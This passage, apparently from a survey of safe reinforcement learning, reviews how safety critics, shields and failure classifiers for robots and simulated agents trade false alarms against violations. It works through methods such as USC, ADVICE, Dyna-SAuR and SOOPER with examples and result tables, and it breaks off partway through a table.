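Suppose a shield has 1,000 candidate rules for telling safe actions from unsafe ones, exactly one of them is always right, and every unsafe action leads to a failure. The shield allows an action if at least one remaining rule classifies it as safe. After each failure, it discards every rule that classified the action as safe. It never raises a false alarm, because it always keeps the correct rule. Each failure removes at least one wrong rule, so there are at most 999 failures.

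A cautious shield allows only actions that all the remaining rules approve. It never causes a failure, but it gets outcomes only for actions the rules already agree are safe, so it never learns anything and its false alarms continue indefinitely.

Apple-tasting theory counts rejecting a good apple and tasting a rotten one as one error each. A robot that wrongly avoids a safe state only takes a detour, but one that enters an unsafe state can fall, so a guarantee on the total number of errors does little to ensure safety. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order of the items, somewhat as a robot chooses where to go next, but still receives no label for items it rejects.

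An operator could correct false alarms by letting the robot try a few blocked actions. The risk depends on how many of the alarms are true. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier raised about 21 false alarms for every true one, so testing alarms at random would correct about 21 errors for each unsafe action the robot tried. If half of the alarms were true, the robot would try one unsafe action for each error corrected. The operator can't know the ratio in advance because the records don't contain it.

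This makes false alarms more harmful during training than afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* justifies its critic's higher rate of false alarms by arguing that avoiding missed dangers is crucial in high-risk settings. That trade is reasonable once a robot has finished training, but while it is still learning, each false alarm also keeps it from collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake.

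### Agents that stop trying

Early failures can make an agent too cautious even if no shield blocks its actions. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Kaustubh Mani, Vincent Mai and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. They used CPO, the constraint method mentioned earlier, and gradually lowered the permitted number of drops per episode. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less of the task, and at a limit of 0.01 drops per episode it stopped moving.

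Mani and colleagues tried to remove the influence of early bad experiences by resetting a standard DQN agent's network now and then. The agent failed far more often during training and performed hardly any better, because the resets erased what it knew about real dangers along with its excessive caution.

### Caution where the critic is unsure

The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which overestimates risk on purpose, is likely to raise more false alarms than a plain critic. Bethell and colleagues argue that this overestimation also harms the policy update, which follows the slope of the critic's estimates to shift each action toward lower estimated cost. Suppose the true cost is 0.9 for an action that clips an obstacle and 0.1 for one that clears it. If the critic estimates 0.95 and 0.9, the agent has little reason to avoid the obstacle. In the extreme case, the critic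 rates nearly every action as unsafe, much like the all-unsafe solution described earlier, and gives the policy no direction.

Their method, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), predicts the total future cost of an action and applies extra caution mainly where the critic is unsure and the predicted cost is high. For each example, the program calculates an uncertainty score

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

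Here g lists how strongly the critic's estimate for that example depends on each network weight. The sum runs over all examples in the training batch, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the estimates for a hundred examples all depend on the weights in the same way, each example has a score of about 0.01. An example unlike any other in the batch has a score close to 1.

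The weight of the extra caution is

w = ln(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

The unusual example therefore gets about 70 times as much caution as each of the hundred similar ones. If its predicted cost is above average and theirs is not, it gets about 140 times as much.

The program multiplies this weight by a term that compares the recorded action with randomly chosen alternatives. According to the text, the loss is higher when the alternatives look safer than the recorded action, so training would raise the alternatives' estimated costs. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would lower them, so it is presumably a misprint.

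Extra caution in unfamiliar places could worsen the closed-corridor problem, and Bethell and colleagues acknowledge that such places could stay "permanently over-penalised". They therefore add a step that picks the examples with the most uncertain cost estimates and moves each estimate towards an average of the costs of its nearest neighbours for which the critic's uncertainty is low, giving closer neighbours more weight. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 0.2, the target is 0.05. A limit on how far the estimates can move in one step guards against bad targets.

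Refinement can lower a falsely high danger estimate for the corridor without anyone entering it. But it assumes that the unknown place resembles its neighbours, so it would also give a low estimate to a narrow hazard between two safe areas.

### What the uncertain critic achieved

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks with five runs each. A car had to reach a goal or press the right button among hazards, a robot arm had to reach a point without moving too fast or jerkily, and the HalfCheetah runner had to stay within a speed limit. In the car tasks, each contact with a hazard added 0.2 to the episode's cost, so a limit of 5 allowed 25 contacts per episode. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode during training.

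| Task (cost limit) | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
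| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC earned the highest reward of these four methods in four tasks, but the plain critic had a lower cost than USC in CarButton1, CarButton2 and FetchReach, as did the conservative critic in CarButton1. PID-Lag, a constraint method without a safety critic, had a lower cost than USC in CarGoal2 and both button tasks, but earned much less reward. USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks.

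The reported 40% reduction in safety violations fits the comparison with the agent that had no safety critic, where USC's cost was 37% and 39% lower in the button tasks. Compared with the conservative critic, USC's cost was 3% to 7% lower in three of the four car tasks and 8% higher in CarButton1.

The effect of excessive caution is clearer in ten test runs after training. In CarButton2, the agent with the plain critic had a cost of zero but never pressed the right button. In both button tasks, PID-Lag also had zero cost and no successes. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs in one button task and 80% in the other. The agent with USC always succeeded in both, but its average costs were 15.9 and 13.6, about three times the limit. In CarGoal2, its average cost was 20.3. Its costs varied a great deal between runs.

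The refinement step may not have worked by removing false alarms. If it had, rewards would probably have risen when the step was added. They rose substantially only in FetchReach, from 0.55 to 3.92, while they fell in HalfCheetah from 6.64 to 3.76 and hardly changed in the four car tasks. But the cost fell in all six tasks, so refinement seems to have helped the critic recognise unsafe states at least as much as it removed false alarms.

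### Comparing the risk maps with the truth

Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of estimated costs with the true map in CarGoal2, where the hazards' positions are known. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the map | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between hazards and safe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| How concentrated the danger is | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

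USC's slope error was 83% lower than the plain critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. The conservative critic had the best contrast, and the paper attributes this to the critic raising costs uniformly. But adding the same amount everywhere wouldn't change the contrast or the slope, so the conservative critic must have raised costs much more in some areas than in others.

A far more accurate slope did not make the agent much safer in the same task. USC's slope error was almost twenty times smaller than the conservative critic's, but its average cost was only slightly lower (5.05 versus 5.28) and its reward only slightly higher (8.84 versus 8.65). The comparison covers a single task, so we can't tell from it whether a more accurate slope matters more in other tasks. USC also needed up to twice as much computing time as the other methods.

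### Telling neighbouring states apart

The refinement step relies on neighbouring states, as does every network that generalises from one state to another. If the classifier flags all tiles as unsafe after the robot falls on wet ones, the network has not learned to distinguish wet from dry. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes a related trap in people, who can develop a lasting bias because they pay attention to only some features of what they judge.

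Mani and colleagues showed the value of the right feature in Island Navigation, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Falling in the water ends the episode and brings a large penalty. To keep the agent from memorising a route, they made four islands with different starting points, goals and shorelines, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent, a DQN, received an image of the whole grid.

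After some early falls, the DQN gave low values to all states, including those far from the water. It then stepped back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended at the 100-step limit. It avoided the water this way but rarely reached the goal.

Another DQN received one extra number, the distance from its square to the nearest water. It quickly learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three steps away. It also explored much more of the island and learned the best route. The image contained enough information to compute the distance, but the plain DQN had not learned to do this from rewards and penalties alone.

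### Counting the steps to a failure

On most tasks nobody can supply such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. Their *steps-to-cost model* divides the possible numbers of steps until the next failure into groups of four, up to a horizon of 40 or 80 steps, and outputs a probability for each group. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps that remained before the failure. If the episode had no failure, all its states get the maximum.

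Suppose a robot has been in each of two postures ten times and fell three times from each. It fell within four steps from a deep forward lean and after 21 to 24 steps from a slight sideways lean. An undiscounted risk estimate would be 30% for both postures. The steps-to-cost model also gives each posture a 30% chance of failure, but it predicts how many steps away the falls are, so the agent can tell that the forward lean is more urgent.

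The program adds these probabilities to the agent's description of the state. They don't block any action or change the reward, so a wrong estimate doesn't by itself keep the agent out of a corridor. The agent can learn from its rewards how much to rely on the probabilities.

Mani and colleagues added the model to four constraint methods and ran each version five times. The table shows results without and with the model for the pen-turning hand and a simulated car in traffic. For the car, each collision counts towards the total cost.

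| Method | Hand: return | Hand: drops in training | Car: success rate | Car: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |

Every method earned more reward and failed less with the model, on both tasks. Simply making an agent bolder or more cautious would usually improve one at the expense of the other. But thousands of drops remained, and results varied widely between runs. CPO's success rate of 47%, for example, had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

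### Data from many policies

As the section on changing data explained, old recordings can mislead a classifier about a robot that has since improved. Here they turned out to be useful. Mani and colleagues compared three kinds of safety information for CPO:

- the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy, which did not help
- the distribution over steps to failure, learned only from the current policy's episodes, which did help
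- the same distribution learned from the episodes of many past policies, which helped most

They explain that the likelihood didn't improve results because CPO already has a critic that estimates cost under the current policy. Past policies probably helped because they had visited more of the environment, including places that the current policy avoids. The model's output also changed less between policy updates. The older recordings make the evidence less one-sided, since they still include a corridor that the robot has stopped using. But this benefit is temporary because the buffer discards old data.

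The model also transferred to a related task. Mani and colleagues trained it while an agent pressed buttons among hazards, then used it for an agent that had to reach a goal. With the model frozen, the new agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than with plain CPO. Training a model from scratch on the new task gave better final results than freezing the old one. Continuing to train the old model gave about the same final results as training from scratch, and the agent met the limit sooner.

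### Richer sensors, harder features

An agent may have to learn from a few distance readings or a full camera image. Mani and colleagues compared three sensors in the goal-reaching task, using CPO with and without the steps-to-cost model. The percentages are calculated from the returns and costs in the table.

| Sensor | Return | Change | Cost per 100 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR distance readings | 6.45 → 11.63 | +80% | 1.61 → 1.49 | −7.5% |
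| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | +150% | 1.91 → 1.66 | −13.1% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | +220% | 2.00 → 1.70 | −15.0% |

The paper reports cost reductions of 20%, 27% and 30%, though its own cost figures give smaller ones. Even by those figures, the model tended to help more as the input became more complex. But the drop for the colour camera, 0.30, is smaller than the standard deviation of either cost figure. Even with the model, the agent with the colour camera had a higher cost than the agent with LiDAR and no model.

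Mani and colleagues point out that the model wrongly rates states at the start of a long chain with no way out as low risk, because the failure at the end is still too many steps away. If the chain has 60 steps and the horizon is 40, the first 20 or so states get the same label as states from episodes without any failure. Mani and colleagues consider such cases unusual for most robots.

### Pushing safe and unsafe examples apart

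A *contrastive encoder* learns features by comparing examples in pairs. It is a network that turns each state and action into a short list of numbers, called a code. Training pulls the codes of similar examples together and pushes the codes of dissimilar ones apart. If d is the distance between two codes, the loss is

- d² for two safe or two unsafe examples
- max(0, m − d²) for one safe and one unsafe example

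where m is a margin. With a margin of 1, a safe and an unsafe example at a distance of 0.5 have a loss of 0.75, and once they are at least 1 apart the loss is zero.

Training on pairs uses each scarce unsafe example many times. A hundred unsafe and a thousand safe examples form 100,000 mixed pairs, so the unsafe ones appear in a large share of the training, though they still record only a hundred failures.

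Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) present a shield called ADVICE in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*. For the first 1,000 episodes, the agent explores without protection. The program then trains an encoder that compresses the sensor readings and the action into two numbers, from which another network must reconstruct the input. To judge a new action, the shield finds the five labelled examples whose encodings are closest and allows the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it tries a grid of alternative actions and takes the passing action with the highest expected reward. If none passes, the shield allows the original action.

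No shield filters the first 1,000 episodes, so they include the outcomes of actions that a shield would have blocked. This keeps the early evidence from being one-sided, but it also allows crashes. Starting the shield earlier reduces those crashes but leaves the encoder with fewer examples, and the shield prevents fewer crashes afterwards.

### Results and limits of ADVICE

In the tests, a simulated car with distance sensors had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. After the unprotected phase, ADVICE had roughly half as many violations as the other methods, which included a conservative safety critic. The main graphs start at episode 1,000 and don't count earlier violations, but Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE also ended with fewer violations than a penalty method that was active from the first episode.

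The drawback was that the agent took longer routes. Where six obstacles formed a wall with gaps, most agents drove through the gaps, while the one with ADVICE went around the wall and earned less reward. With twice as much time per episode, its reward came close to that of the others. The detour is sensible if the gaps are dangerous for a car with noisy steering and a false alarm otherwise, but the reward figures don't show which it was.

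The comparison also included a version of the table of mistakes from Shperberg and colleagues. It blocked no actions during training in any of the tasks, because no new combination of about 32 sensor readings and an action matched a stored one. ADVICE could use its records because the encoder put similar situations close together. A shield trained in a setting with randomly placed obstacles also cut violations by more than half when the agent moved to the setting with the wall.

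ADVICE can loosen or tighten itself by changing how many of the five neighbours must be safe, between three and five. The printed rule loosens it only if the recent rate of violations is below

μ − √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the rate over the last 25 episodes. This number is negative or zero unless more than half of those episodes ended in a violation, so a reasonably competent agent could never earn more freedom. In the paper's example run, the shield also loosened when the two sides were equal, which happens after a full window without any violation.

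Bethell and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a new example is at most exp(−γ²/2σ²), where γ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe code and σ is the amount of random noise in the codes. If γ is three times σ, this is about 1.1%. But the bound uses a γ measured on the stored examples and assumes that a new example differs from them only by noise. The code for a new kind of danger may fall in the middle of the safe group. A training run of ADVICE took 12 to 24 hours, compared with 3 to 5 for the other methods.

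### The labels an encoder needs

A contrastive encoder learns to separate examples that have different labels. ADVICE labels an action unsafe only if it led directly to a crash. It labels an action safe if it was the first of an episode or led directly to the goal, and it excludes all other actions from training. An episode of several hundred steps that ends in a crash therefore supplies two labelled examples.

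This avoids many of the doubtful labels discussed earlier, but it leaves out the examples that would best prevent false alarms. If the car passes close to an obstacle without touching it, we know from the record that the manoeuvre was possible, but the training program does not label it safe. The encoder has to place these near misses by how closely they resemble crashes, first steps and arrivals, and they probably look more like crashes. As with Zhang and Guo's one-step labels, any earlier warning also depends on a state's resemblance to the labelled examples.

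*Enhance Exploration in SafeRL with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses a contrastive encoder to reduce false alarms, which had trapped the agent near the starting point, where it never earned any reward. The method trains the encoder on states labelled safe or unsafe and uses its codes for an additional check of the agent's current state. With this check the agent explored again, but it also committed more violations.

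## Teaching the classifier from data other than the agent's own failures

A classifier can learn from sources other than the robot's own falls. Another robot may already have fallen in the same building, a simulator can produce falls without damaging a robot, and an engineer may have a slow, cautious controller that already works. In this section, unless otherwise noted, a state or action is unsafe if failure is likely to follow under the policy that the classifier evaluates.

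### Recordings of earlier failures

Before the robot begins its task, Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., described in 2020 and published in 2021) uses a file of recorded violations to learn where violations happen. One policy then learns the task, and a recovery policy, also learned from the recordings, takes over when the task policy's next action looks too risky. SQRL also trains its critic before the task, but on the agent's own practice runs.

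With 200 recorded falls, a classifier has 200 unsafe examples before the robot takes its first step. But the recordings don't show when the danger began, so the labelling problem remains. They can also create a shortcut, as old and new gaits can. If an operator tipped the robot over to record the falls, the classifier may learn to recognise the push. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) add in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that Recovery RL only works for stable systems. A walking robot falls over if it stops acting, so recovery is much harder for it than for a wheeled robot, which usually stays where it is.

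*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) tested whether a classifier trained in one environment works in another. The agent first practised for 4,000 episodes on a grid of 100 squares with one moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm. The program labelled a state unsafe if a collision followed within two steps. The classifier's inputs included the directions the agent and the obstacle were facing and the distance between them, none of which depends on the map. The classifier reached 92% accuracy and an F1 score of up to 0.83.

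The agent then learned to reach a goal on three new grids of 225 squares. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, a hand-written policy moved the agent out of the obstacle's path and made it wait. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, without and with this protection, for two standard learning algorithms.

| New grid | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% → 6.2% | 17.0% → 1.1% |
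| 2 | 14.8% → 3.2% | 10.1% → 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% → 4.8% | 9.2% → 2.7% |

The agents also earned more reward in all six cases. Some of the improvement came from the hand-written policy, which was already designed to dodge the obstacle. The percentages exclude collisions during practice. Entezami and colleagues point out that many real tasks have no practice area with similar dynamics, and that a good safe policy can be hard to define.

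Sometimes the earlier data contain hardly any violations, for example because careful operators recorded them. For such cases, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a written description of unsafe states. A large language model helps turn the description into a cost function, and a learned model of the environment helps estimate the risk of reaching those states. On a range of simulated tasks, learning methods produced fewer violations with this addition than without it. But someone has to be able to describe the danger in words, which is easier for "too close to the wall" than for an unsafe combination of joint speeds.

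### A critic trained before the task

The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* estimates the safety of whole options instead of single actions. An *option* is a fixed routine of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. The probability that an option is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. If three steps are safe with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the option is safe with probability 0.72.

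The critic learns this by bootstrapping. After a step from s to s′ during option o, its target is

y = p(s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(s′, o)]

where p(s, a) is the probability that the step itself was safe, β(s′) is the probability that the routine ends in s′, and P(s′, o) is the critic's estimate for the rest of the routine. Every routine ends within a limited number of steps, so this equation has only one solution even without a discount. The all-unsafe solution that troubled the undiscounted critic of Castellano and colleagues can't occur.

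The earlier results, near-zero violations with pre-training and cuts of 87% and 83% without it, come from the larger of two maps. The 83% cut is relative to a baseline that used a Lagrange multiplier. That baseline committed about 770 violations in tuning runs on the larger map, so learning the critic online would leave roughly 130. On the smaller map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking close to pedestrians could fail. Violations on that map were 99% lower than the Lagrangian baseline's with pre-training and 80% lower without it.

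The task is much easier than controlling a robot with continuous joint angles. The larger map has 43 × 43 squares, an on/off switch for school hours and four options, so the critic has to learn only 14,792 values, which fit in a table. A training run lasts 500,000 steps, enough to visit many squares repeatedly.

Hand-written rules also provide the probability p(s, a) by checking whether the next square contains a pedestrian or belongs to a forbidden zone, so nobody has to work out which step caused a crash. The experiments assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise.

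The four options never change, which may be the biggest advantage. As the agent learns the task, it picks different options, but each option stays exactly as safe as it was, so the pre-training data never go out of date. When a robot learns to walk, the movements themselves change, so data about its earlier movements may no longer apply.

The near-zero figure covers only violations that occurred while the agent was learning its task. The paper doesn't report how many occurred while the pre-training data was being collected.

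### Failures that happen only in a model

A network that predicts the next state from the current state and action can simulate as many falls as needed. It can sometimes produce kinds of failure that were absent from its latest training data. The robot model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object, even after fine-tuning on only successful demonstrations.

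Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, uses imagined failures to train a filter, which plays the role of a shield. An unsafe state here is one from which failure within a certain time is almost unavoidable. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some starting data, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Learn the model. Seven networks learn to predict the next state from the recorded steps. Where their predictions disagree too much, the program treats the model as uncertain.
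2. Train the filter entirely in imagined runs. A run ends when it reaches a failure or an uncertain region.
3. Test the filter in further imagined runs, and keep training it until the runs stop getting longer.
4. Train the task policy with the filter switched on, both in the model and for 40,000 steps in the real environment. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the filter changes its actions.
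5. Add the real steps to the data and return to step 1, training a new filter and a new task policy from scratch.

The filter divides actions into permitted and forbidden, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For a cart that a motor pushes with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the filter outputs a single number. Its sign gives the permitted direction and its size gives the strictness. An output of 0.1 permits any force of at least −0.8, and 0.5 permits only pushes to the right. An output of −0.9 permits only pushes to the left with a strength of at least 0.8.

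In training, the filter earns 1 point for each imagined step that stays in safe and certain territory, and loses 100 points when the run leaves it. With a discount of 0.99, a state from which the run will end after T steps has a value of

(1 − 0.99ᵀ · 2) / (1 − 0.99)

This is about −81 if ten steps remain before failure, zero if 69 remain, and 100 if the run never fails. A small extra penalty for strictness keeps the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

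The program can begin imagined runs from any state, so unsafe examples are no longer rare. In the cart task, 30% of the imagined runs started from states 10 to 50 steps before the end of earlier failed runs. This range is meant to capture states in which a better filter could still have prevented the failure. When Eisele and colleagues started all imagined runs from ordinary starting states instead, the cart failed more often during real training.

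### Why the filter avoids uncertain regions

Suppose the recordings contain leans of up to 15 degrees. For a lean of 30 degrees, the model has to extrapolate, and it might predict that the robot swings upright again. A filter that avoided only predicted failures could then learn to steer the robot into a 30-degree lean, for the same reason that an agent maximizing reward tends to enter dangerous states that a classifier misses. Ending the run at the edge of the uncertain region removes this incentive.

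The drawback is that the first filter treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous, including safe ones. Later rounds can correct some of these false alarms. As the robot collects real data near the edge of the familiar region, the model's uncertainty falls for more states, and the next filter permits more actions. In the cart task, the goal was far outside the starting data, but the familiar region grew until the cart could reach the goal, with at most one failure along the way.

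Eisele and colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motor commands. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the competing methods. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart task and about as much as the best one on the walker. A model-based method that ignored safety earned more on both tasks.

The failure totals exclude any failures while collecting the starting data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker (about 22 hours of walking at 50 steps a second). A stabilising controller produced the data, but every second action was replaced with a random one, so a real robot might well have fallen many times before Dyna-SAuR began. The competing methods that had no access to this data were allowed the same number of practice steps before the count started, so the comparison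 is reasonably fair, but the totals understate how many failures learning from scratch would involve.

The walker's familiar region also grew less than the cart's, and the walker's reward stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues suggest that expanding this region efficiently is still difficult when there are many state variables. The method also relies on the seven networks giving different outputs wherever they are wrong, but like the critics in an ensemble, they can all make the same mistake.

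### When every action looks unsafe at first

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the shield from a learned model instead of training it on imagined runs. They assume that the program is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. The program estimates each probability by counting how often each outcome occurs, and gives it a range that narrows as data arrive.

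Suppose an action sometimes makes the agent slip, and the range for the slip probability starts at 0% to 100%. With the default method and settings, the range changes as follows if the agent slips once in every ten attempts:

| Attempts | Slips | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5% to 55% |
| 90 | 9 | 9% to 19% |
| 990 | 99 | 9.9% to 10.9% |

A program called a model checker then uses the worst probabilities within these ranges to calculate the agent's chance of avoiding a violation for the next 100 steps if it acts as safely as possible. The shield permits an action if this chance is at least 95%.

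Before any data arrive, the worst case is very bad everywhere, so the first shield classifies almost every action as unsafe. Blocking them all would leave the agent unable to act, so when no action passes, the shield permits the safest one and any others within one percentage point of it. The program recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. After one or two updates, the default shield was mostly using its normal 95% rule in four of the five test environments. The exception was the environment in which an aircraft had to avoid another plane moving at random, because the other plane's behaviour took more data to learn.

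The shield has the same trouble with closed corridors as the delivery robot, but it can close a corridor before an agent has fallen there. It doesn't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions the agent has hardly tried. Brorholt and colleagues get around this by switching the shield off for a random 5% of steps, on which the agent can pick any action. When they limited random exploration to actions the shield permitted, agents in two environments failed to find better routes, so correcting the false alarms requires some real risk.

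Assuming the worst doesn't always lead to the safest policy either. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on. Because the agent kept using this route, its probability ranges narrowed and it looked safer than routes with little data. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield instead assumes the best probabilities in each range and blocks an action only once there is evidence against it.

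In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield calculated from the true probabilities. How far the shield looked ahead had a large effect on the finished policies. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe when the shield looked 6 steps ahead and 4.0% when it looked 100 steps ahead, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3. The shield also needs a complete list of states, which is possible for these environments, with between 202 and 2,000 states each, but not for a robot with continuous joint angles.

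### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An engineer who already has a cautious policy that works can use it as a backup. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, lets the agent explore until the cautious policy has to take over to keep the episode within its cost limit. Here a policy is "safe" if the expected total cost of its violations stays within this limit, so a safe policy may still commit some violations.

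Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used up 6. Before each step, the program estimates what it would cost to take the agent's next action and then follow the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. As described earlier, this estimate includes an extra charge for uncertainty. If it comes to 3, the agent may go ahead. If it comes to 5, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over. (The actual calculation also discounts later costs.)

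The critic always evaluates the same cautious policy, so the critic's training data doesn't become obsolete when the agent's gait improves. The estimate still depends on how capable the cautious policy is. If that policy can't recover from a steep lean, SOOPER has to intervene before the robot leans steeply, even once the agent could recover by itself.

The agent also has to learn to act without the cautious policy. It trains in a learned model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent gains by finding a route that earns more without triggering the switch. In two tasks, agents trained without these early endings continued to incur high costs.

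The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It also proves that the average gap in reward between the agent and the best safe policy shrinks as training goes on. The proofs require a cautious policy that stays within the limit in every environment consistent with the initial model. They also assume that the real environment is one of these, that it changes smoothly with the state and action, and that its random disturbances are normally distributed. The first two conditions are the hardest to check on a real machine, because doing so requires knowing how wrong the model could be.

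In the SOOPER experiments, the cautious policies came from simulators with altered physics or from recorded data. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER stayed within the limit even when random disturbances, which the proofs don't cover, changed the agent's actions by up to an eighth of their full range.

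The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout. They repeated the test with a cautious policy learned from 25,000 steps of real driving, recorded while a different policy from a simulator drove the car. The car again improved without exceeding the limit.

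The agent can also learn how to do the task from the cautious policy. In one test, agents had to reach a goal half the usual size. The agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned the task, while agents that started from scratch didn't learn it within 200 episodes. Another agent started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule to get out of danger. It also stayed within the limit but learned more slowly.

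### When the robot leaves the data behind

Outside data helps only to the extent that it resembles the states the new policy reaches. If the robot learns a faster gait and encounters kinds of unsafe states that aren't in the recordings, the classifier's error rate can rise, as in the earlier example of the narrow passage.

A model of the environment has the same limit. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned environment models, argues that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe to use. A model can predict ordinary walking almost perfectly and still be wrong about the few steps before a fall, which hardly affect its average score. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes blind spots in safety filters trained on a model's predicted trajectories, which can lead to violations when the model is wrong. It proposes using the model's prediction errors to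 adapt the filter while the robot is operating.

New data from the robot itself can fill some of these gaps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), agents whose cost model had learned only from earlier data performed about as well as the competing methods. Updating the cost model during training, with labels from states the new policy had reached, brought the agents closer to meeting the safety limit on both tasks tested. The update used fewer labels than the model had received beforehand.

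## How reliable these classifiers have been, and what could replace them

Most papers on safety classifiers report only violations and reward, so readers can't tell how well the classifier worked. Suppose two robots each fall ten times during training. The first robot's policy proposed 100 unsafe actions, and its shield stopped 90 of them. The second robot's policy proposed only ten, and its shield stopped none. A paper would report ten violations for each robot, even though only the first had a useful classifier.

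In this section, a step is unsafe if a violation followed later in the same episode, unless otherwise noted.

### Why papers rarely report the classifier's errors

One reason is that researchers follow standard evaluation protocols to make their results comparable. Keswani and colleagues, for example, evaluated their method, FOCAL, with a public benchmark's protocol, which scores a policy by its average reward and its average cost from violations. Another reason is that the correct labels and the outcomes of blocked actions are usually missing, as earlier sections explained.

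Exceptions include the comparison of two fall predictors and the risk maps described earlier. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) evaluates safety predictors for camera-controlled systems by their F1 score, their rate of missed dangers (called the "false positive rate" in the paper) and the gap between predicted and observed probabilities.

FOCAL shows how much a violation count can depend on the policy. It learns from a fixed data set, and its safety critic, called the hazard critic, estimates the worst violation that would follow an action if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. At each step, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest expected reward among those the critic rates as safe. If the critic rates none of them as safe, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

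Keswani and colleagues kept the critic and this selection rule the same and changed only how widely the policy spreads its candidates. In a car navigation task, three fixed spreads led to costs of 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit, while a spread that narrows near danger brought the cost down to 0.80 times the limit. All four agents used the same critic, but only the one with the narrowing spread was safe by the benchmark's standard.

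### Errors of a critic trained on fixed data

In an appendix, Keswani and colleagues measured the hazard critic's errors on the actions their trained agents took. The first and last columns of numbers below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Task | Unsafe steps | Missed dangers | False alarms | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0% | – | 9.2% | 0% |
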